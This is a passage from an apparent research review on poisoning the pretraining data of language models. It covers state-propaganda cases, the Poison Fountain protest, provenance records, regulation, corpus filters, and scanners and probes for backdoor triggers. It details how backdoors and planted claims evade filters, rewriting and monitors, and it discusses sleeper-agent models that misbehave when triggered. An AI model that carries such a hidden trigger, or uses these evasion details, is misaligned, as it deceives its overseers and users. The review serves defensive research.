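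This is strong evidence that a major model trained on a piece of state propaganda, and search played no part. But a model that continues an article from its first sentence may not assert the article's claims when a user asks about them, and DFRLab didn't report testing whether this one did. RT also wrote the article for human readers, so the case doesn't show an attack on the model.

The same test failed on Reliable Russian News, a site from the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that developers won't necessarily train on an archived page. That is true, but the failed test is weak evidence for it, because models reproduce only a little of their training data word for word. Common Crawl stored empty pages from Chinese-linked sites in a network called Glassbridge, because their articles load only when a browser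 runs the page's code.

If a model repeats a Kremlin claim, tracing it to Pravda would be difficult because overt state media are far more common. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted 8.26 million English pages from Russian state-controlled outlets in FineWeb, about 200 times the number of Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl. State media of all countries made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, but 93% of those pages came from outlets under government editorial control, up from 39% in 2013. The recent jump occurred mainly because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers. State media supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur.

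### The closest case: Chinese state media

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to meeting all four conditions. The researchers compared known Chinese state-coordinated articles with CulturaX, an open corpus made largely from Common Crawl, and found matches in more than 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents (1.64%). Commercial models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from this material, so they had probably been trained on similar text.

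The team then gave an open model additional pretraining on different sets of Chinese documents. State-scripted news made its answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable. Other state media had a smaller effect, and general Chinese web text had the smallest. Because the researchers controlled the training data, they could separate the effect of training from that of search. Commercial models showed a matching pattern. When human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in both languages, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time.

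The evidence on the commercial models is indirect, since their Chinese and English answers could differ for other reasons, including post-training. Waight and colleagues also do not show that the Chinese government meant to influence chatbots. They call the effect "institutional influence", meaning that a state that controls its press shapes what people and models later learn from it. Their results still suggest that government text on the open web can shift a model's answers without a trigger or any special technique. The researchers also warn that governments now have more reason to try this deliberately.

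Bloomberg journalists obtained 73 documents dating from 2023 to 2026 from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays their findings. The documents propose Wikipedia-style reference sites, including a German project of about 200,000 pages, to influence both search engines and chatbots. The agency's operators built at least three such sites for Armenia before a hosting company blocked them. These findings are better evidence of intent than anything known about Pravda, but they don't show that any model changed.

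### Poison Fountain and other protests

Some opponents of AI poison data openly. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, supplies website owners with faulty code and text to serve to AI crawlers. On its website, the project's members call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to "inflict damage" on it (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

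Landymore wrote at the launch that it was unclear how many sites would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the material. No one has yet publicly reported a measured effect on any model. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues described a project that depends on a few developers, while most members of its Reddit forum promote, discuss or question it. In the polarised online communities they studied, which included both supporters and opponents of AI, data poisoning made up 4.6% of the actions against AI. It was much more common for artists to try to alter their own pictures so that models would learn less from them.

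Poison Fountain's task is also harder because it aims to make models worse in general. Judging by the work of Halder and colleagues, a few hundred documents would have almost no such effect. The project's central service also helps defenders, since a laboratory can collect samples from it and train a filter on them. The laboratory would have to keep collecting, because the developer has announced 11 new versions of the generator.

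Another protest had a visible result in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI search answers stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from JD Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes this partly to members of a Reddit forum who invent stories for AI systems to pick up, and partly to the software's mistakes in combining sources. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one such forum, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August. Posts that recent could hardly have been in a finished model's training data by June, so the story probably reached the answers through search.

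Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found a single page from a Nepenthes maze in FineWeb. It is still the best-documented protest text in a pretraining dataset, but nobody has linked it to a change in a model.

### Why the lack of a confirmed case proves little

No attacker is publicly known to have compromised a frontier model through its pretraining corpus. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote their paper, and the cases since all lack at least one piece of the evidence needed to show such a compromise.

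Official statements don't fill the gap. VIGINUM's exposure of Pravda established that the network existed. Mukhina (2026) reports in *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare* that Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, warned in October 2026 that Russia was flooding chatbots with millions of fake articles. OpenAI responded to the Demos findings by saying that it filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns, and Mistral said that it takes disinformation extremely seriously. In InternetUA's account of these replies, neither company said whether such material is in its pretraining data.

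Public records of AI failures mostly capture what users can see, such as a chatbot repeating a hoax. One article in the AI Incident Database infers from such answers that the models' training data contained Russian disinformation. The answers alone can't establish this, though it may well be true. A backdoor would be even less likely to be recorded, because users would have to trigger it by chance, recognise the result as more than an ordinary mistake, and trace it to pages in a corpus they can't search.

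How much the silence should reassure anyone therefore depends on the chance that an attack would have come to light. Suppose someone starts with a 20% suspicion that some frontier model contains a planted backdoor, and thinks the public would have heard about it only 5% of the time. Hearing nothing should lower the suspicion only to

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 19%.

If the public would have heard about a poisoning 80% of the time, the same lack of reports would lower the probability to about 5%. The starting figure is arbitrary, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the chance that the public would hear. The lack of reports is decent evidence against damage severe enough to spoil a model's ordinary answers, because such damage would be hard to miss, but it is almost no evidence against a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

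The laboratories could find out much more than outsiders can. Each could count the Pravda pages in its own corpus, then ask the finished model about the claims on those pages with search turned off. *TildeOpen LLM* reports filtering the network's domains out of its training data. If the larger companies published their counts, outsiders would learn more about training-time influence than from another audit of chatbots with search turned on.

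## Recording and verifying where training data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from, when the developer collected it and what was done to it. A laboratory that wants to count the Pravda pages in its corpus, for example, has to know which website each document came from. This information is easy to lose, because a curation pipeline strips pages down to text, merges copies, sometimes has a model rewrite them, and shuffles the results into training batches.

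A developer with good records can work out which models were trained on data from a tampered source. But the records won't reveal the tampering, because an accurate entry for a poisoned page looks the same as one for a clean page.

### What to record for each document

For each document, a usable record holds:

- the source, meaning the exact web address or the name of the dataset and its supplier
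- the time of collection, and the program or person that collected it
- a cryptographic hash of the original file and another of the extracted text
- each processing step, with the software version and any score that decided the document's fate
- the licence or other permission
- the person or team responsible for including it

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists several of these fields and adds the prompt and random seed for synthetic data. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a national standard from China's market regulator, SAMR, requires developers to keep a web page's address attached to its text as metadata.

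Records are more useful if different organisations can link theirs together. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) points to W3C PROV, a family of standards that describes provenance as entities (such as a page), activities (such as a filtering run) and agents (such as the person who ran it). *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes signed, versioned and time-stamped dataset descriptions with hashes and licences. It notes that model cards, the short descriptions developers publish with their models, have no integrity checks. *TAIBOM* lists poisoning detection among its uses, but its hashes catch only changes made after somebody signed the dataset.

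Many records identify only whole datasets. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) notes that existing systems often protect their logs well but leave out the history of individual samples. An entry that reads "Common Crawl, October 2026" covers 2.16 billion pages, so it is little help in finding a particular one.

### Following one page after an alarm

The table traces a hypothetical page on a small gardening site through steps like those Graf and colleagues studied. In this example, Common Crawl visited the page on October 14, 2026.

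| Step | What the developer records | What the developer can find out later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crawl | Address, time, archive file, hash of the page | Whether the crawler came before or after the tampering |
| Text extraction | Program, version, settings, hash of the text | Whether the program kept the comments |
| Rules and language test | Rule versions and English score (above 0.65 to pass) | Why the page passed |
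| Deduplication | Addresses of the copies it removed | Which other sites carried the same text |
| Quality scoring | Topic, score, threshold, number of repeats | How often the page appears in the final mix |
| Rewriting | Model, version, prompt, link to the original | Which synthetic documents came from the page |
| Training | Run, stage and batch numbers | Which models trained on the page, and when |

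In December the site's owner reports that an intruder controlled the site from October 10 to 20. The developer looks up the address, sees that the crawler visited during that period, and finds every batch that contained the page or a rewritten version of it.

The developer can also use the batch numbers to work out how much training it could keep by going back to an earlier saved version of the model. If all the poisoned pages entered in a late stage, it could keep most of the run. But if 250 of them are scattered at random through the run, the first will appear, on average, after only 0.4% of the training. The developer could instead go back to about the 40% point, when the model has seen around 100 of them, and continue without the rest. That would rely on Souly and colleagues' finding that 100 documents were too few, which may not hold for other behaviours.

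A developer may also suspect poisoning because of how the model behaves, for example when a user reports that a certain phrase makes it produce gibberish. The developer then has to search the training text for that phrase, and a list of addresses and hashes can't be searched this way. Waight and colleagues could find Chinese state media in CulturaX because they had the text itself.

Even a complete record of where training data came from won't show who wrote a comment on a page, whether the author meant harm, or whether the page changed the model's behaviour.

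The record should also cover datasets and models the developer downloaded. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead to malicious code running on a user's machine. The paper is about post-training, but a developer that uses a downloaded model to rewrite web pages for pretraining also depends on that model's history.

### Signed lists of files

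The simplest protection is to hash every file and digitally sign the list of hashes. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the list hasn't changed since it was signed.

The NSA recommends that developers sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. An edited file should be added as a new entry, with the change documented, instead of overwriting the old one. Developers should verify the database's certificate each time a training run opens the database. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the data.

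Checking files against a signed list detects changes that an intruder or employee makes after signing. The developer still has to trust the signer, who may have unknowingly signed poisoned data, and trust that nobody stole the signing key. A dishonest publisher could also give different users different lists, each with a valid signature.

### Public logs

Carlini and colleagues propose addressing that last problem with an idea from web security called certificate transparency. A browser uses a site's certificate to check that it has reached the real site. The companies that issue certificates can make mistakes or be hacked, so public logs list the certificates they issue, and a site's owner can look for any it didn't request.

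A dataset's maintainer would publish each version of the list of addresses, captions and hashes, and users could check that they had all received the same one. Carlini and colleagues suggest the same for stored collections such as Wikipedia snapshots. They would also like public logs of download software, so that nobody could secretly send a malicious version to selected users.

Such logs usually rely on a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that one document is in a log the size of Olmo 3's final mix, the operator needs to supply only 32 hashes, about one kilobyte, because

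2³¹ < 3.87 billion < 2³².

The log is append-only, so anyone who has kept an old root can check that the operator has added entries without altering earlier ones.

*Atlas* (2025) extends this to the whole development process. At each stage, software signs a description of the data and what was done to it, then submits the description to the log. An auditor could notice, for example, that a file's hash changed between filtering and training.

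A log operator could still show different roots to different people, so independent observers have to compare what they receive. Someone also has to look at the entries. Site owners have a reason to watch for certificates in their own names, but it's less clear who would watch a list of five billion images. I expect the main benefit to come after someone has found a bad version of a dataset, when every user can check whether they have it.

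### Proving which data went into a model

A dishonest developer could log one dataset and train on another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that makes this harder to hide. After each training step, or at chosen points, the developer records the step number, the documents in the batch, the model's test scores and a commitment to the new weights, which is a short value that binds the developer to those weights without revealing them. A chain of hashes links the entries.

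An auditor then checks that the document list matches the dataset the developer committed to, that the chain is unbroken, that the first and last commitments match the starting and finished models, and that the scores are consistent. These checks would expose someone who rewrote the history later. They don't prove that the listed batch produced the recorded weights, so the auditor still has to trust that the developer's original entries were honest.

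Repeating part of the training would be a stronger check, but two runs on the same data can end with slightly different weights. *SciCheck* (2026) addresses this with a training plan fixed in advance, a judge model, and a commitment after every pass through the data. That schedule suits small scientific models better than language models, whose commitments would be very far apart because they see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times.

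*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove to an auditor that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Producing these proofs takes far more computing than the calculation itself, which is a serious obstacle for pretraining.

A developer worried about poisoned web pages from outsiders needs only an ordinary log of its training batches, since it has no reason to falsify its own records. Proofs are for customers and regulators who don't want to take the developer's word for what it trained on, and they would be just as valid for a model trained on poisoned data.

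### What the law requires

The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

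The template is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. It has fields for copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but none for checks against poisoning. Developers must name their crawlers and state when they collected the data. The list of scraped domains covers only the top 10% by amount of content, so a small hijacked site would probably be missing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content or to all content combined.

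The AI Act mentions poisoning in Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate their training data. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit decisions. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments have moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. So the EU's most explicit rule on poisoning doesn't apply yet, and it covers particular uses of AI, not general-purpose models as such.

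### Official standards and advice

China's standard, GB/T 45652, took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory. However, according to CSET's translation of a companion standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the companion supports the filing and registration of AI services, which gives companies a reason to comply. CSET questions how enforceable the companion's stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

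SAMR asks for more traceability than the EU does, although developers don't have to publish the results. They must label each training batch so that they can trace its contents, and assessors check the source information on at least 1,000 samples from each type of source. SAMR only recommends detecting and removing poisoned data, and assessors treat this as optional.

The standard's other checks are a poor substitute. Assessors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, looking for illegal or harmful content, and at least 96% must be free of it. If 250 documents in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's were poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 in 3,900 chance of including any of them.

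The NSA's guidance has no legal force and is aimed mainly at organisations that use AI in their own work. It recommends the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed: hash checks against split-view poisoning, and a random copying order or a review period against frontrunning. It also recommends that curators certify, as far as they can, that a dataset was clean when they published it. It advises users to accept only snapshots that "a trusted party" has verified, but doesn't name one for Wikipedia.

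For open web crawls, where neither remedy works, NSA suggests trusting material only when many websites agree. This would stop an attacker with one site, but the Pravda network could pass the test by publishing the same claims across its own sites. NSA also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

The NSA suggested adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, provided there are only a few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that this made little difference to backdoors, though it may still help against planted claims.

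NIST's taxonomy is also voluntary. It recommends provenance information for datasets and models as well as for software, and warns that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult". It therefore suggests treating a model as an untrusted part of any system and designing the rest of the system to limit the damage from a bad output.

### What laboratories disclose about their own records

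An outsider can't tell from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 or OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra whether the company could trace one page to a training batch, or who can alter its stored data. Outsiders can trace documents in Olmo 3's training data themselves because that data is public.

A closed laboratory could give evidence of how well it tracks its training data without releasing the corpus. It could pick a web address at random, time how long its staff take to list every model trained on text from that address, and publish the result. The NSA similarly asks developers to provide test results showing that their filters work.

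### What records cost

Records of the documents used in training take little space, so storage is a weak reason not to keep them. At a generous 300 bytes per document, a record of Olmo 3's final mix would take about 1.2 terabytes, a twentieth of the space the text needs. A list of which document went into which batch, at eight bytes per document, would add about 31 gigabytes. Recording every rejected page in the raw crawl as well would take about 76 terabytes, so a developer might reasonably keep less detail about rejected pages.

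Keeping copies of the original pages is harder. A developer that uses Common Crawl can record which archive file each page came from and fetch the page again, as long as Common Crawl still has it. A private crawl has no public backup, and storing its pages for years raises the same copyright and privacy problems that led publishers of image datasets to distribute only lists of URLs.

Privacy rules can also conflict with append-only records. SAMR requires developers to delete personal information when the person concerned asks, and NSA accepts that developers may need to delete old material. One compromise is to delete a page but keep its hash and batch numbers. The developer would still know when the model trained on the page, but could no longer read it to look for a trigger.

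### Whether openness helps attackers

Google objects to naming its datasets because the details could help attackers. This objection is strongest for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, since the list shows attackers exactly which addresses users will download later. It is weaker for text a laboratory has already stored, because changing the source pages no longer affects the stored copy, although a list of those pages may help an attacker guess which pages the next crawl will visit.

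Keeping filters secret may also protect less than expected. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference in how often pages with planted comments and pages with ordinary comments passed the filters, so an attacker may have little need to know the filters' details. They tested only short comments and one set of public filters, so a laboratory still has some reason to keep its exact thresholds private.

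A laboratory could publish the root of a Merkle tree of its training data records when it trains a model and show the entries only to auditors, who could then confirm that nobody had changed them since. It should mix a secret random value into each entry's hash. Otherwise, anyone given a hash could test it against public web pages to find out which page it came from.

The European Commission also recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. The owner of a hacked website could use the answers to warn the affected laboratories. An attacker who owns a domain could use them to learn whether a planted page had been scraped. Developers could make the answers less useful to attackers by giving them only for whole domains and only after a model's release, but this would also delay help for the owner of a hacked site.

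## Filtering the corpus and testing the trained model

Developers can use records to trace a poisoned page only after someone has identified it. To find poison, they can search the corpus before training or test the trained model for its effects. Many of the encouraging results for both approaches come from small fine-tuning datasets in which attackers had poisoned at least 1% of the examples. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, a share thousands of times smaller was enough to plant a backdoor.

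### What the standard filters catch

None of the usual filters was designed to detect poison. Deduplication would reduce the number of copies if an attacker put the same page on a thousand sites. Graf and colleagues used a deduplication step that compares whole documents, and it had no effect on comments planted on different pages. Comparing passages as well would catch comments repeated word for word. Language tests and rules about a page's form don't assess its claims.

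Of the filters, quality classifiers come closest to judging content, but they mostly score how closely a page's style and subject match reference text such as Wikipedia. A false statement in a well-written article therefore hardly changes the score.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested data filtering on the output of Poison Fountain, a protest service that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers. They collected 2,000 samples in August 2026, checked 322 by hand, and found at least one false fact, misused programming tool or piece of broken logic in 68% of those they checked. The public data pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, still kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files.

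DCLM's quality classifier accepted 42.6% of the poisoned text but only 11.2% of raw web pages, so it clearly does not work as a poison detector. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, which probably resembles the classifier's reference text more than a typical web page does. Genuine documentation would be a fairer comparison than raw pages, many of which are clutter.

A developer could instead ask a language model to check each document for errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human annotators and measured how well the labels agreed using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.92 among the humans, but ranged from 0.16 to 0.57 between the models and the humans.

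Better models may be better at filtering, but the computation required is also an obstacle. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much computation as training it on that token. A checker as large as the model being trained would therefore add about a third to the computation needed for pretraining, and one a tenth of that size would add about 3%.

### Filters aimed at poison

Graf and colleagues suggest changing how the curation pipeline handles comments, but they haven't tested any of their proposals. One is to separate comments from the rest of the page, then either drop them or filter them on their own. At present, a bad comment can pass the quality classifier because it appears with a good article. Scoring the comment by itself would prevent that, though a few dozen words give a classifier little to work with. Dropping all comments is simpler but would also lose useful discussions,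 such as answers on help forums.

They also propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By their counts, only about 0.8% of crawled pages allow this. A developer could include such pages at a tenth of the normal rate and lose less than 1% of the corpus. An attacker who would otherwise have got 1,000 anonymous comments into the data would get about 100. Reducing the weight of these pages wouldn't affect comments from registered accounts, or poison on the attacker's own website.

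A third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag new comments as riskier. New comments are normal on any active discussion page, so nearly all of these warnings would be false. The comparison might work better as a delay: a developer could accept only comments that appear in two successive crawls, which would give the site's moderators time to delete bad ones. This would require two copies of each page and wouldn't help on sites without moderators.

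Website owners can help too, by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and using software that flags repetitive comments. Because WordPress runs most of the pages with comments, Graf and colleagues think that protections there could reduce the risk considerably.

The NSA suggests trusting material only when many websites agree on it, but this method has no published detection rate for web corpora either. Applying it to whole pages would remove much good writing, since a first-hand account or a new research result may appear on only one site. It makes more sense for individual factual claims. A developer would have to count the agreeing sites before deduplication removed the copies.

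On smaller datasets, researchers have also tested anomaly detectors, which flag examples that differ from the rest, and influence methods, which estimate how much each training example contributed to what the model learned. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests an anomaly filter on image-text pairs. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on mathematics examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence to find poison in data for fine-tuning summarisation models.

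| Study | Test data | Poison detected | Clean examples flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *TraceGuard* | 19 poisoned image–text datasets | 98.4% on average | 5.4% on average |
| *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* | 5,000–30,000 fine-tuning examples, 10% poisoned | Over 86% | About 1%, judging by its precision |
| *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* | 5,040 clean and 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples | 0–40% | About 1–2% for the anomaly detectors |

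TraceGuard performed far better than three older filters on the same data, the best of which found 46.9% of the poison and flagged 23.0% of the clean examples. But a filter for captioned images can check whether the image and caption match, and this check isn't possible for a web page. In the mathematics data, where the poisoned examples resembled ordinary ones, most versions of the detectors found none of the poison.

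Poison can look ordinary to both readers and programs. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz and colleagues taught a model a harmless secret behaviour through pretraining text that didn't contain it. A standard quality classifier rejected all of their poison, but they expect that future versions could be stealthier.

Published detection rates may also be too optimistic. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reviews 21 evaluations of filters that screen the documents a chatbot retrieves while answering. Twelve gave no false-alarm rate for the setting that users would run. One filter missed 19% of the poisoned passages in the original test, but 76% after the researchers removed an artefact of how the test passages had been written. A pretraining filter screens training data instead of retrieved documents, but it could fail in the same way if it was tested on artificial poison.

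### A million false alarms

Even an excellent detector would mostly flag clean documents, because poison is so rare. The share of flagged documents that are really poisoned, called the precision, is

precision = (*r* × *P*) / (*r* × *P* + *f* × *C*),

where *P* and *C* are the numbers of poisoned and clean documents, *r* is the share of poison the detector catches, and *f* is the share of clean documents it flags by mistake.

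A detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag a million documents in a corpus with a billion clean ones. If the corpus also contained 250 poisoned documents and the detector caught them all, about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged document would need more than eight years of full-time work, and might still not recognise the poison.

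*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* reported precision above 88%, but on data that was one-tenth poisoned. At the same error rates, in a corpus of a billion documents with 250 poisoned, the method would flag about 13 million clean documents, or roughly 60,000 for every poisoned one it flagged.

However, a developer can discard the pages the detector flags without reviewing them. Discarding a million pages would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, and even a 5.4% false-alarm rate might be acceptable to a developer with text to spare. In that case, the number of poisoned documents the detector misses matters more than the number of false alarms.

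False alarms do more damage if they are concentrated in one kind of text. For example, a filter that removes dangerous commands might also remove much of the writing that teaches a model about computer security. A developer that simply discards everything the filter flags also won't learn whether there was an attack, or whether its earlier models trained on the same poison.

### What rewriting removes

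Rewriting web pages with a language model, as some developers do, removes unnatural strings but keeps most planted claims. Graf and colleagues measured this by planting four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the quality filters, splitting the text into paragraphs, and having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

| Type of poison | What the team looked for afterwards | Pages that still had it |
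| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish backdoor | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Backdoor that repeats instructions | Word-for-word repetition after the trigger | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak backdoor | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Jailbreak backdoor | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Planted claim about a company | The claim | 65.3% |

At a survival rate of 1.2%, an attacker would need to get about 21,000 gibberish documents to the rewriting step for 250 to remain afterwards. For planted claims, the attacker would need only about 1.5 times as many documents as without rewriting.

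The jailbreak results are mixed. A harmful answer without the trigger can't teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger appears, but it could still make the model somewhat more willing to give harmful answers in general. Ordinary safety tests can detect that general willingness more easily than misbehaviour that depends on a trigger.

Graf and colleagues used one model and one instruction for the rewriting, and they didn't train new models on the rewritten pages, so the effect of rewriting on a trained model is unknown. The protection also disappears if a developer trains on the original pages alongside the rewrites.

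### Testing the model's behaviour

Ordinary capability tests showed no sign of the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining. More specialised tests check for side effects of poisoning, or for answers that are odd in a consistent way.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test for attacks on a single kind of task, such as writing verse. The test searches the model's answers for words that recur unusually often, ignoring those that the base model also uses for that task. Of 108 models with poisoned instruction-tuning data, 77 scored above the detection threshold, including all 53 in which the attack had worked. But in one example, a clean model's frequent use of "make sure" gave it a score of 0.74, the same as one of the poisoned models.

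This method suits poison that enters after pretraining. If the poison is already in the pretraining data, the base model may show the same odd behaviour, and the test would treat it as normal. In one of the study's cases, the test missed an attack because the base model happened to use the planted word too.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects in about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 percentage points, up for some backdoors and down for others. The team detected these changes by training a clean copy of each model for comparison, which a laboratory that suspects its only pretraining run would not have.

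### Searching for an unknown trigger

A developer that recovers the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor directly. Microsoft researchers published the most complete attempt at this in February 2026. The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

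1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs using different settings. Some of these outputs repeat training examples.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and measures the effect inside the model. A trigger tends to draw attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and change it from what the model would otherwise have written.
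4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and five of six with one that produces insecure code. It didn't need the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often worked. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

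Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the planted behaviour holds only for the search for candidates. The final step used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A different kind of backdoor might need a new score, so the tester must have some idea of what to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner requires the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

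The team planted its own backdoors by fine-tuning and didn't test the scanner on any from pretraining. This difference could matter a great deal. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the model produced text in proportion to its training data, 510 outputs would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any poison. Memorisation could make poison more common than that, but a marker that introduces a user's message seems more likely to bring out fine-tuning examples than web pages.

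The first step can also fail with other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports drawing 512 unprompted outputs from a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it. The researchers tested the scanner's premise but didn't run Microsoft's full procedure.

Testers can also try many possible triggers. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the tester knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but has no training data or clean model. They tried about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, on roughly 150 prompts for each model. The real trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was among the top three in 17.

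These results measure how well the method recognises a trigger, because the team had put the real one on the list of candidates. A tester who didn't know the trigger could try every token in the vocabulary if the trigger were a single token. But 24,000 tokens already make 576 million pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would require 86 billion outputs.

Some models also misbehaved in response to almost anything. In one, 97% of random tokens changed the answer, so ranking first meant nothing. Methods that build a string step by step to bring out the bad behaviour found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues could screen out most of these jailbreaks by measuring how each string affects the model internally, but they too had planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning.

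Triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement of the year, are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues report in an Alignment Forum post that they recovered such triggers from models with toy backdoors when they already knew the planted behaviour, but that their methods failed in more realistic settings.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead looks for the trigger in the weights of a fine-tuned model. This search is manageable because a fine-tune is a small, recent change to the model, whereas a backdoor from pretraining is mixed in with everything else the model learned.

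A useful next step would be to run these methods on models like those of Hu and colleagues, which acquired backdoors from a poisoned web corpus and retained them after post-training. The researchers know the triggers, so they could tell whether a scan had succeeded.

### Watching the model from the inside

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. Anthropic researchers tried probes on *Sleeper Agents* models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a prompt that activates the backdoor would score higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers could build the probes from general examples of good and bad behaviour, without the trigger.

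The probe can raise an alarm while people use the model, but it is less useful before release because it has nothing to detect until somebody supplies the trigger. A high AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise at a practical threshold. As with a corpus filter, even a low false-positive rate would produce many false alarms if the monitor checked millions of prompts a day. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors came from fine-tuning, and according to the same analysis, the result may not hold for a different family of models or for an attacker who trains against the probe.

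*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from Inria in France, examines harmless backdoors that make a model switch languages. The researchers broke the internal activity of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off the features that recognise a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

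*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise the language of a text continued to classify the triggered input as English through most of the later layers, even though the model was about to switch languages. Both studies started from known triggers. They help explain how a backdoor works but don't establish that a probe could find an unknown one from pretraining.

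A developer that saves versions of a model during training could also look for sudden changes between them. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises one such method, POTS, for treating poison present early in training as normal. That would be a serious weakness if the poisoned pages were scattered through pretraining from the start.

### Repairing or containing a poisoned model

If the developer finds the poisoned data, the most reliable remedy is to delete it and repeat the training it affected. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a backdoor from a trained model.

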